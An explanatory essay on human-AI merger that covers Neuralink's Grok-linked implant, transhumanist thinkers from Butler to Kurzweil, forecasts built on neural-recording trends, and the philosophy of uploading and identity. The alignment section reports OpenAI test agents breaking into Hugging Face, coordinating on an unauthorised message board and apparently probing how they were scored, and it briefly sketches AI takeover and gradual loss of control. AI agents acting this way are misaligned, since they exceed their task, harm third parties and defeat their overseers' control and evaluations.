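# Human-AI merger: transhumanist predictions and their place in debates on AI risk

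## What merging with machines means and who has predicted it

Human-AI merger is the idea that human minds and computer systems will come to work as single agents. Its main advocates are transhumanists, who believe that people may and should use technology to change human nature well beyond its present limits. Many of them expect much of this change to come through brain implants, artificial brain tissue or software copies of brains. They also expect that people will be able to copy, edit, speed up or redesign minds, as is possible only with software today. The idea is over a century old in outline. It has become more pressing since AI companies began trying to build machines that match or surpass human thought, because some people see merging as a way to stay in charge of such machines and others see it as a way of giving up.

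A modest version of this merger took place in a private home in October 2026. Engineers from Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, spent 72 hours with a man who has a Neuralink implant as a participant in the company's speech trial. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and can no longer speak. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent (a program that takes a series of actions by itself to reach a goal) carries it out on his computer. The agent runs on Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI.

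The implant is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, or stimulates the brain to put information in. Earlier users mostly steered a cursor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了*, explained that a user with a cursor has to make every small movement and click, perhaps a hundred for one job, and watch throughout, whereas a user with an agent gives it one sentence and the software works out the steps. The user therefore gets far more done per decoded word, but also makes far fewer of the decisions along the way, which critics of merger have reason to care about.

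This is quite far from what transhumanists predict. Ashlee Vance, a journalist who has followed Neuralink since 2018, described the company's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, as having AI "fused right into his brain". This was part of what Silicon Valley calls "the Merge", which Vance's *The Merge* explains as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Arbaugh's account is more sober. He told Kantrowitz (2024), in *Full Q&A*, that his implant has 1,024 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls his right hand, and that software learned to move a cursor by matching the signals to his attempted hand movements. He added that he had never felt like a different person. The man in the speech trial likewise sends words out and gets the results back through his eyes and ears, as anyone at a computer does.

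The channel is also slow. A man using a different speech implant, from the University of California, Davis, averaged 56 words a minute, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. Ordinary English conversation runs at roughly 160, so people who can still talk would communicate faster by talking. The Grok link is a prototype that Neuralink has tried with one person, and the company has published no detailed figures on its accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

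Still, the case fits a loose definition of merger, in which a human mind and a computer system work as one agent. How well it fits depends on how much the person and the computer each contribute to the action. When a man tells Grok to open a video, the wish is clearly his. Another Neuralink user, Bradford Smith, had Grok turn a text of his into full answers to people's questions, according to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*. In that case, it is harder to separate his contribution from Grok's.

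### AGI, alignment and loss of control

Arguments about merger use most of the vocabulary of the AI risk debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. It doesn't have to be artificial, which is why some transhumanists hope to become superintelligent themselves.

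Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It is hard partly because a system can score well on the measure its designers chose while doing something they never wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The journalist Chris Hedges, introducing an interview with the historian Jill Lepore, said the swarm had developed its own goals (Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*).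 METR's narrower reading was that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Even on that reading, they plainly went outside the task.

OpenAI contained those agents. Loss of control is the state in which humans can no longer do this at the scale that matters and so can no longer steer society's future. It could happen suddenly, through an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize power despite human resistance. It could also happen gradually, without any system disobeying anyone. Suppose that firms let AI systems choose investments, then armies let them choose targets, then officials let them draft laws, and each step saves money or wins an advantage. At some point people would find that they could not take the decisions back, because they no longer understood them or depended too heavily on the machines.

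Whether merger would protect against either kind of loss depends heavily on what sort of merger it is.

### Four routes

Implants connect a living brain to a computer through electrodes. In the ambitious versions, signals travel in both directions, so an answer from an AI would arrive as something like a thought or a memory.

Gradual replacement would swap brain tissue for artificial parts, a few cells at a time, until none of the original tissue remained. Each part would do the job of the cells it replaced, and if all went well, the person would not notice the change.

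Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, means reproducing a particular brain in software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run it. Uploading or gradual replacement could transfer a mind to a machine only if something like functionalism is true, the view that a mind depends on how its parts interact, whatever they are made of.

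Close use of AI without an implant is the simplest route to merger and the only one open to most people in 2026. Someone who drafts, remembers and decides with an AI system all day, even just on a phone, may form one working unit with it.

People often say "merge" without saying which of these they mean. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the word for nearly the whole range. Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, recounted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that Altman has suggested a merge might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and that he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" is uploading our brains into the cloud. If befriending a chatbot counts as merging, the merger may well have begun, but that is very little evidence about when, or whether, anyone will upload a brain.

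### What would make human nature machine-like

Besides new tools, transhumanists predict that human nature will become machine-like, meaning that people will gain properties of software that they now lack. The examples below are imaginary, and all assume a mind that runs as software.

- Copying: a firm emulates one excellent engineer and runs a thousand of her. Each copy wakes with the same memories and the same belief that she is the original, and they grow apart from that moment.
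- Backup: a man saves his state on Monday and dies in an accident on Tuesday. His family restarts him from Monday's file, and he has lost a day.
- Editing: a smoker deletes her craving for cigarettes. Her employer, with the same access, could delete her wish for weekends.
- Pausing: a traveller stops his own program for a voyage of two centuries and experiences the trip as an instant.
- Speed: on hardware that runs her a thousand times faster than a brain, a scientist lives through a year of thought in just under nine hours.
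- Design for a purpose: engineers build a mind that enjoys auditing accounts and has no interest in anything else. Natural selection never aimed at a job, but a designer can.

Torres adds that uploaded people would never age, since software does not, and could share memories and personality traits with each other. According to Torres, the boundaries between individuals would then weaken until everyone merged into one hive mind. Such sharing seems possible if uploading is. The hive mind prediction also assumes that people would choose to merge or be unable to resist, but people who could share everything might well share selectively.

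The routes differ in how many of these properties they would bring. Whole brain emulation would bring nearly all of them at once, because an emulation is a file and a running program. Editing is a partial exception because, unlike copying, it requires knowing which part of the model produces the trait to be changed. Gradual replacement would bring these properties only if engineers could read the state of the artificial parts and write to it. Implants and everyday AI use bring almost none, so in the mergers that exist so far, only the machine half has these properties. For example, anyone with the right files can copy Grok, but not the man who gives it orders.

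A second gap in the prediction is that human nature might not change even if minds could be redesigned. A society with emulations could outlaw copying people, or punish anyone who edited a mind without its consent. Anyone making the prediction needs a reason to think that people will want the changes, or that those who refuse them will lose out to those who accept. Much of the later argument about AI risk depends on that reason.

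### From Butler to Kurzweil

The English writer Samuel Butler set out early versions of both sides of the present argument about merging with machines. In 1863, while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand, he wrote *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. It treated machines as a kind of life that evolves, with humans as the breeders, and concluded that people were creating their own successors and growing more dependent on them every day. Butler proposed, with at least some irony, that every machine be destroyed. Two years later, in *Lucubratio Ebria*, he explored the opposite idea, that machines are extra limbs and a person with tools is a more highly developed creature than a person without them.

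In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the Irish-born physicist J.D. Bernal imagined people who, after some decades of ordinary life, have their brains surgically moved into a cylinder that feeds them and connects them to mechanical senses and limbs. These brains could link to form compound minds that would outlive any single member. Bernal did not expect everyone to agree to this. He thought humanity might split, with the unaltered part living on Earth in something like a well-run zoo.

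The word "transhumanism" in its modern sense owes most to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it as the title of an essay in his 1957 book *New Bottles for New Wine*. Huxley did not discuss joining people to machines in the essay, and he wrote of man "remaining man". He wanted humanity to realise possibilities it had neglected, chiefly by improving the conditions in which people grow up. He contributed the name and the claim that the species could take charge of its own development.

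J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist, brought computers into the discussion with *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Before writing it, he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer could do that work while the human set the goals and judged the results. This is the fourth route to merger, and it requires no implant or change to the brain. Licklider expected machines eventually to do most thinking alone. He guessed that people might first have fifteen years of productive symbiosis, but admitted that it could be ten or five hundred.

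Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Mind Children* (1988) how a person might leave biology behind. In his best-known scene, a robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, simulating each layer, checking the simulation against the tissue and then removing the tissue. By the end, the patient exists as a program. Moravec wrote that this would make copies, backups and faster thought possible. He also called the machines our children and said we should be glad to see them succeed us.

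In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought this intelligence might be an AI, a human very closely linked to computers, or a biologically improved human. He called the human-computer path "intelligence amplification" and thought it an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. The paper was the first to present merger as an alternative to AI, rather than as something people might do with it.

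In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated trends in computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. He proposed that robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain and connect it to computers outside. The artificial part of each person's thinking would keep growing while the biological part stayed the same size, until nearly all of the thinking was artificial. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

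These writers predicted rather different things, so counting them as seven independent predictions of the same outcome would be a mistake. Butler was at least half joking, Huxley was not thinking of machines, and Licklider wanted a better way to do research. The full prediction, in which people become machine-like and machines surpass any people who remain, appears only from Moravec onwards.

### Three roles in the argument about AI

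In debates on AI risk, some people propose merger as a remedy. They argue that if AI systems are going to outthink unaided humans, humans should augment their own minds with machines. Musk and Altman have both argued this way. Because the aim is to keep humans in control, the argument requires the human part of the combination to keep making some of the decisions.

Some also see merger as a way humanity could lose control. People and firms that hand more of their thinking to machines may outcompete those that hand over less, and once everyone has done so, nobody can easily stop. On this view, merger could go as planned for each person who chose it and still leave humanity as a whole unable to decide its future. Torres has a related worry about access, and expects the very rich to reserve uploading for themselves.

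Finally, some people see merger as a reason to accept machine successors. If the minds of the future descend from ours, whether as uploads or as the "mind children" of Moravec's title, perhaps the end of biological humanity would be no worse than the passing of a generation. Lepore, in her conversation with Hedges, objected to how casually technology executives talk about cutting the ties to other people, communities and the planet that, for most of us, make us human. A defender of succession has to say which of those ties a machine descendant would keep, or why losing them all would not matter.

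## How the predicted dates are worked out

Most of the dates people quote for a merger come from Ray Kurzweil, who gets them by extending trends. He picks something measurable, such as how much computation a thousand dollars buys, and collects its past values. If they have doubled at regular intervals, he assumes they will keep doubling and calculates the year in which they will reach a level he thinks matters. The method has worked fairly well for computers, but it is much less convincing for links between brains and computers, because the closest available trend rises far more slowly than his predictions require.

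The arithmetic works like compound interest. If a quantity starts at N0 and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if the doubling time T is one year and 74 years if T is 7.4. A target ten times higher adds only 3.3 doublings, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the target and still get roughly the right date. An error in T matters more because it changes the length of every doubling.

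### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines, starting with those that processed the 1890 US census. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling about every year by the time he wrote.

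Kurzweil explained this by feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the simplest version of the model. Let V be the power of computers and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge (V = c1W) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power (dW/dt = c2V). Together, these give W = W0e^(c1c2t), which is exponential growth. To get the upward curve as well, he added the assumption that spending on computers also grows exponentially.

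To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his 2001 curve, $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. The capacity of ten billion brains would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. Each date after the first marks a further 100,000-fold improvement, and the intervals shrink from 14 years to 12 and then 10 because Kurzweil assumed that progress would accelerate.

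The usual objection is that exponential growth eventually stops, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil accepted this for any single technology, which he thought follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argued that a new technology takes over each time, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each done. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

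This is a decent reply for computing, where buyers hardly care what a chip is made of. It is weaker for brains, because engineers can change the instrument but still have to use it on the same soft, living tissue. The equations do not resolve this problem, because they assume that knowledge grows with computing power and leave out surgery, infection and healing.

Kurzweil also accepted that fast hardware would not be intelligent by itself. He thought the most compelling way to create the software was to scan the human brain in detail and copy its design, though he also mentioned training large neural networks. AI companies have since made most of their progress by training networks on huge amounts of text and other data. His forecast for AI may therefore come true without the brain scanning he expected, which would also have helped to connect AI to the brain.

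### From human-level AI to a millionfold mind

Kurzweil's sequence of predictions begins with human-level AI in 2029. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he expects brain-computer interfaces to bring artificial components into people's decisions during the 2030s. He expects nanobots, the blood-cell-sized robots from his 2005 book, to play the main role by linking the brain to the cloud. He told *The Guardian* that this would increase intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

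A millionfold increase is 20 doublings. Fitting them between 2029 and 2045 requires one about every ten months, which is close to the pace Kurzweil claimed for computing in 2001. If the increase is in the computation a person can use, cheaper chips might well deliver it, and a phone would be enough to access it. An increase in what the person can think would instead depend on the connection between brain and computer.

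There is no trend to extend for that link, because nobody has built a nanobot that connects a human neuron to a computer. N0 is therefore zero, and doubling it still gives zero. Kurzweil may be right that such devices will arrive in the 2030s, but that date is his judgement about when they will be invented and can't be derived from the curve for computation.

### How his earlier predictions turned out

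Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which other people have since graded. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 list into 172 predictions, and nine volunteers graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their verdicts, 42 percent were true or weakly true, 46 percent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A second group, which Malo Bourgon recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

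Kurzweil scored his own predictions far higher. Armstrong reported two of these scores, 102 correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The second is 86 percent, a figure admirers still repeat, as in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026).

Some of the gap comes from how people count. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two even though the change he predicted had not happened. Several predictions may also depend on a single trend, such as faster chips, in which case they tend to come true or fail together. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who assesses himself very badly. That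 seems fair, although nobody had worked out what score to expect by chance, or how another forecaster of 1999 would have done.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions, and the results were worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12 percent as true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false (rounded). Wrong predictions about virtual reality lowered Kurzweil's score considerably. He had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to fool people about who was in the room, and fully convincing artificial touch.

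For predictions of merger, the kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made matter more than how many he made. A reader who had graded the earlier list commented under Armstrong's results that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but did much better on software. The reader credited him with predicting speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, all of which became good only shortly before 2020. This is one reader's impression rather than a count. If it is right, the 2029 date for AI deserves more trust than the prediction about nanobots, which are new hardware that has to work inside a living brain.

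### What the neuron-recording trend implies

Neuroscientists have tracked the growth in how many neurons they can record at the same time, an ability that a link between brains and the cloud would need. Nobody has a growth curve for such links themselves. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons recorded had been doubling about every seven years for five decades. Their fit to 56 studies gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years, according to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*.

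Stevenson and Kording also predicted that physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years. This has largely held. Musacchio reported that laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands, using optical methods or Neuropixels probes, slivers of silicon carrying thousands of tiny electrodes. Extending the trend worked in this case, but what it predicts further ahead is a problem for Kurzweil.

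A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Going from 1,000 to 86 billion takes a little over 26 doublings. At 7.4 years each, that is about 195 years, which puts the date around 2221. To finish by 2045, the number would have to double about every nine months from now on, ten times as fast as the trend.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reported that Stevenson had updated his figure to six years, and fitted two curves to the data for electrodes. The curve with a constant rate gave 4.5 years, while one that allowed progress to speed up fitted better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson reran the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. The table shows how long growth from 1,000 neurons would take at a few of these rates, if each stayed constant.

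| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to 1 million neurons | Years to 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 74 | 195 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's update, reported by xcorr | 60 | 158 |
| 4.5 years | xcorr, constant rate | 45 | 119 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, rate reached in 2021 | 36 | 95 |

If the acceleration also continues, xcorr projects about a million neurons by 2045, which would still be 86,000 times too few for the whole brain.

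The best case for Kurzweil in these data comes from optical imaging, in which researchers make neurons light up when they are active and film them through a microscope. xcorr put the doubling time for imaging at slightly under two years. Imaging also starts from a higher number. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) cited a recording of a million cells in a mouse. The human total is about 16 doublings from a million, so at two years per doubling, recordings would reach it in the mid-2050s.

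There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Tissue scatters light, and the glow follows a neuron's firing only slowly and roughly. Urai and colleagues noted that recording more cells means accepting lower speed, a weaker signal or less depth. Researchers have recorded nearly every neuron in small transparent animals, such as the larval zebrafish with its 100,000 neurons, but a human brain is large and opaque. Urai and colleagues speculated that recording a whole mouse brain could be two decades or more than a century away, and a human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons.

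### How many neurons a link would need

Kurzweil could answer that he doesn't need all 86 billion neurons. This is partly right. Neurons share a lot of information, and Urai and colleagues described cases in which a few patterns account for most of a large group's activity. In one experiment, a program that guessed an animal's choices from the single strongest pattern did almost as well as one that used all the data. The implants described in the previous section get useful commands from far fewer than a million neurons.

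If a million neurons were enough for the link Kurzweil has in mind, his date would look much less strange. At one doubling every 3.6 years, the wait would be 36 years, and xcorr's accelerating curve reaches a million in 2045. But nobody knows whether a million would be enough. A choice between two options is simple, so a simple pattern can reveal it, but a half-formed idea may need a more complex one. Kurzweil has also sometimes asked for much more. In 2001 he wanted billions of nanobots to pass through every capillary and capture every important detail of the brain. That would seem to require close to the full 26 doublings.

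Recording more neurons may also improve results less than the raw count suggests. Musacchio described how Stevenson and Kording tested models that predict one neuron's firing from the activity of the others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so each doubling added about the same amount. If that number grows exponentially over time, accuracy improves only at a steady rate. This result comes from recordings that captured a tiny share of the relevant cells, and it may not apply to other tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that exponential growth in inputs produces exponential growth in abilities.

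The recording trend also covers only signals coming out of the brain. A link to the cloud would have to send answers into the brain as well, and the number of neurons scientists can record from does not measure how well they can send signals to neurons.

### Whether AI could speed up the biology

Kurzweil responds to slow trends by arguing that they date from before medicine became an information technology. He often cites the Human Genome Project. He told Fortune that it was only 1 percent finished after seven years and critics called it impossible, but seven more yearly doublings completed it. As AI improves, he expects biology in general to follow the same pattern.

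Part of this is plausible. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology might improve even faster than computer speed and provide new ways to get data out of the brain. AI could help design the molecules and take over the tedious work of deciding which signal came from which neuron. A new recording method might therefore break the old trend, much as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

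Comparing brain implants with genome sequencing is generous to the predictions, though. Laboratories could sequence DNA outside the body, on many machines at once, and did not have to repeat the stretches they had finished. A brain has limited room for probes, which damage the tissue around them. Surgeons must also wait to learn whether an implant is still safe after five years, and more capable computers do not shorten that wait.

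Kurzweil's prediction depends on human-level AI speeding up neural recording. If the number of neurons recorded doubles every 3.6 years until such AI arrives in 2029, reaching a million by 2045 would then require a doubling about every 21 months, a rate that imaging has already achieved in animals. Reaching all 86 billion neurons in the brain would require a doubling every seven or eight months for 16 years. A million seems conceivable if AI arrives on time and turns out to be very good at biology. Recording all 86 billion would require something that nobody has yet described in enough detail to forecast.

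### Forecasts of AGI made in 2026

Kurzweil's predicted date for AI has become fairly ordinary. He told Science Friday that by 2029, and probably sooner, an AI would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge talking by text could not tell it from a person. On the Moonshots podcast, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he was more cautious than Musk, whose date for AGI was 2026. Kurzweil answered that systems might remind people of AGI by then but would not convince them.

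Some forecasts made in 2026 are at least as fast as his. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*). A July 2026 list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

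Other forecasts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and AGI here means an AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could pass Kurzweil's test long before it met that standard, so the forecasts disagree by less than the 20-year gap suggests. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

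The economist John Quiggin doubts the whole exercise of predicting dates. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reissued his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book as an answer to current claims, under the line that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. People have been predicting fusion power within 20 years for a very long time. The comparison is reasonable for the singularity but fits AI itself less well, because AI systems have improved quickly by most measures since 2005.

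The 2029 date is towards the early end of serious forecasts for AGI, and the trend in computation gives it some support. Even if it proves right, the brain link would not follow on schedule. At 3.6 years per doubling, recordings from a million neurons would arrive around 2062, so people would have to wait more than three decades after machines could match human thought before joining them in the way Kurzweil describes.

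## Whether a person could survive as a machine

Even if engineers learn to run a human brain as software by the dates Kurzweil predicts, anyone considering the move would still need to know whether the software would have experiences or only behave as if it did. They would also need to know whether a conscious copy would be the same person as the original. Showing that the copy is conscious would not settle this, because a conscious program with all the original's memories could still be somebody else, as an identical twin is.

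Most transhumanists are confident on both counts because they think a person is a pattern, which could run on other hardware. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls this view patternism, quoted Kurzweil's version of it in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). Kurzweil compared himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years while the water constantly changes. He wrote that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. That is an overstatement, since neurons keep most of their DNA for life, but much of the brain's material does change while the person survives. So survival doesn't require keeping the same matter. But Kurzweil's view makes the stronger claim that keeping the pattern is enough, and the stream comparison doesn't show that. Scanning a brain and starting a program somewhere else is very different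 from a body replacing its molecules in place, a few at a time, with others of the same kind.

### Whether software could have experiences

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there probably is for a bat and probably isn't for a stone. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two views about which systems can be conscious. Functionalists think that a suitably organised machine would be conscious, while biological theorists think that no nonbiological system can be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce experience any more than how silicon could. This is a weak reason on its own, because we know that neurons do produce experience but don't know whether silicon can.

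His main argument uses a finer version of the operation by Moravec's robot surgeon, one that replaces the brain neuron by neuron instead of layer by layer. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns how the neuron responds to its neighbours, takes over its job and moves on to the next.

1. Each device does exactly what its neuron did, so the neurons around it carry on as before.
2. The patient therefore behaves as she would have without the operation. If she would have called herself conscious, she does so at every stage, including the last, when no neurons remain.
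3. Along the way, her experience vanished at a single swap, faded over many swaps, or stayed.
4. It did not vanish at a single swap, and it did not fade.
5. So it stayed, and a brain consisting entirely of devices is conscious.

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step. To argue against sudden vanishing, Chalmers suggests dividing the swap that ends her experience into ten smaller ones. Either her experience fades over the ten, or it vanishes at one of them, which the surgeon can divide in turn. If it still vanishes suddenly however small the swap, all her experience would have to depend on one neuron or a fraction of one, which seems very unlikely.

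Fading is harder to dismiss. Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white while praising the red of the tulips and picking the red ones out of a mixed bunch. She would be sincere and reason as well as ever, but she would be completely wrong about what she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this hard to take seriously. A sceptic could point to Anton's syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture and make up stories to explain it. The woman with the tulips would show no such problems, so her mistake would be much stranger than theirs.

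If the argument works, it extends from devices in the head to software. The devices could do their processing on an outside computer and communicate with it by radio, so that after the last swap the whole pattern is running there. A familiar objection is that simulating something doesn't produce it, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers replies that this is true of some properties, such as being wet, but not of properties that depend only on organisation. A simulated computer, for example, really is a computer. He thinks consciousness also depends only on organisation, but his reason is the tulip case, so someone who accepts that consciousness could fade during the swaps need not agree.

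### The biological reply

John Searle, probably the best-known critic of the idea that programs can think, could accept that consciousness might fade as chips replace neurons. His general argument rested on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones people hand in. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient who goes blind as silicon chips replace parts of his brain. The patient tries to say that he is going blind, but hears his own voice report that he can see. He is aware of what is happening to him but can no longer control what he says.

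Searle's story fits badly with the first step of the argument, which he accepted in order to tell it. Every chip does what its neuron did, whether that neuron was involved in thinking or in moving the mouth. If thinking "I am going blind" requires the brain to do something different from what the neurons would have done, the patient cannot think it, because no part of his brain is doing anything different. He could have the thought only if it made no difference to how his brain works.

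The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives grounds for rejecting the first step. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. A digital computer follows an algorithm, which fixes the order of its steps but not their exact timing. Brains may also depend on processes that no algorithm reproduces exactly, such as continuous electromagnetic fields, fine differences in timing, or chemicals that drift freely between cells. Some biological functions, such as digestion, also need particular materials. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would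 have to include metabolism. A device that did everything such a neuron does would need some chemistry of its own.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers had already answered a similar objection from the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who argued that neurons adapt too much to be treated as fixed parts. He replied that the extra detail makes simulation harder but not impossible, and that an upload need only match the brain to within the range of its own background noise.

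This leaves a biological theorist with an awkward choice. If a brain full of digital parts would go wrong, so that the patient started to slur her words or forget what she was doing, the argument fails at its first step, and engineers will find out when their emulations don't work. If the patient would behave normally, to within the usual noise, the first step is close enough to true, and the theorist has to accept that people could lose their experience while sincerely reporting that they hadn't. Someone who already thinks that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation", in the words of the subtitle of Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, may accept that conclusion.

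Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objected that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, and he considers artificial consciousness more plausible in machines that are more like brains or organisms. This leaves room for a middle position, in which a replacement neuron with real electric fields and a real metabolism might keep its owner conscious. But nobody could copy such a neuron as a file or run it a thousand times faster, so a person who survived this way would gain very little of what makes uploading attractive.

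### If the scan leaves the original alive

Even if functionalism is true and the upload is conscious, the original person may not survive. Chalmers imagines a machine that scans the brain of a man called Dave without harming it. One conscious being, BioDave, gets up and goes home. Another, DigiDave, wakes in a computer with the same memories. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps the house and the friends. If the scanner destroys the brain instead, DigiDave is exactly as he was in the first case. If he wasn't Dave then, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could make him Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a digital twin behind.

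The main theories of personal identity give different answers, and the table sets them out on the assumption that the upload is conscious.

| View | The scan destroys the brain | The scan leaves the brain alive |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Dave survives as DigiDave | Both qualify as Dave |
| Closest continuer | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave is BioDave |
| Bodily continuity | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave |
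| Parfit | Dave has what matters in survival | Dave has what matters twice over |

Psychological theorists think a person continues wherever their memories, plans and character continue in the right way. On this view a person could survive uploading, but a problem arises if the biological original survives too. If the original, BioDave, and the upload, DigiDave, are both Dave, then they must be the same person as each other. They can't be, because BioDave is eating dinner and DigiDave is a program that has never eaten.

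One repair identifies Dave with whichever later being is most closely related to him. That being is BioDave while he exists, and DigiDave when he doesn't. But this makes DigiDave's identity depend on somebody else. If the machine jams and leaves BioDave alive in another building, DigiDave is no longer Dave, although nothing has happened to DigiDave.

Bodily theorists avoid the puzzle because they hold that a person lasts as long as the living brain or organism does, which makes copies irrelevant. But their view seems to give too much weight to the biological material when everything Dave cares about has continued without it.

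In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that when one person has two successors, we stop asking which is the original. He imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain and putting each half into a new body. If only one half survived, we would say that the patient had lived, so it would be odd to say that the patient had died because both halves survived. Yet the patient cannot be identical to two different people. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological relation between earlier and later selves, rather than identity, and that a person can have this relation to more than one successor.

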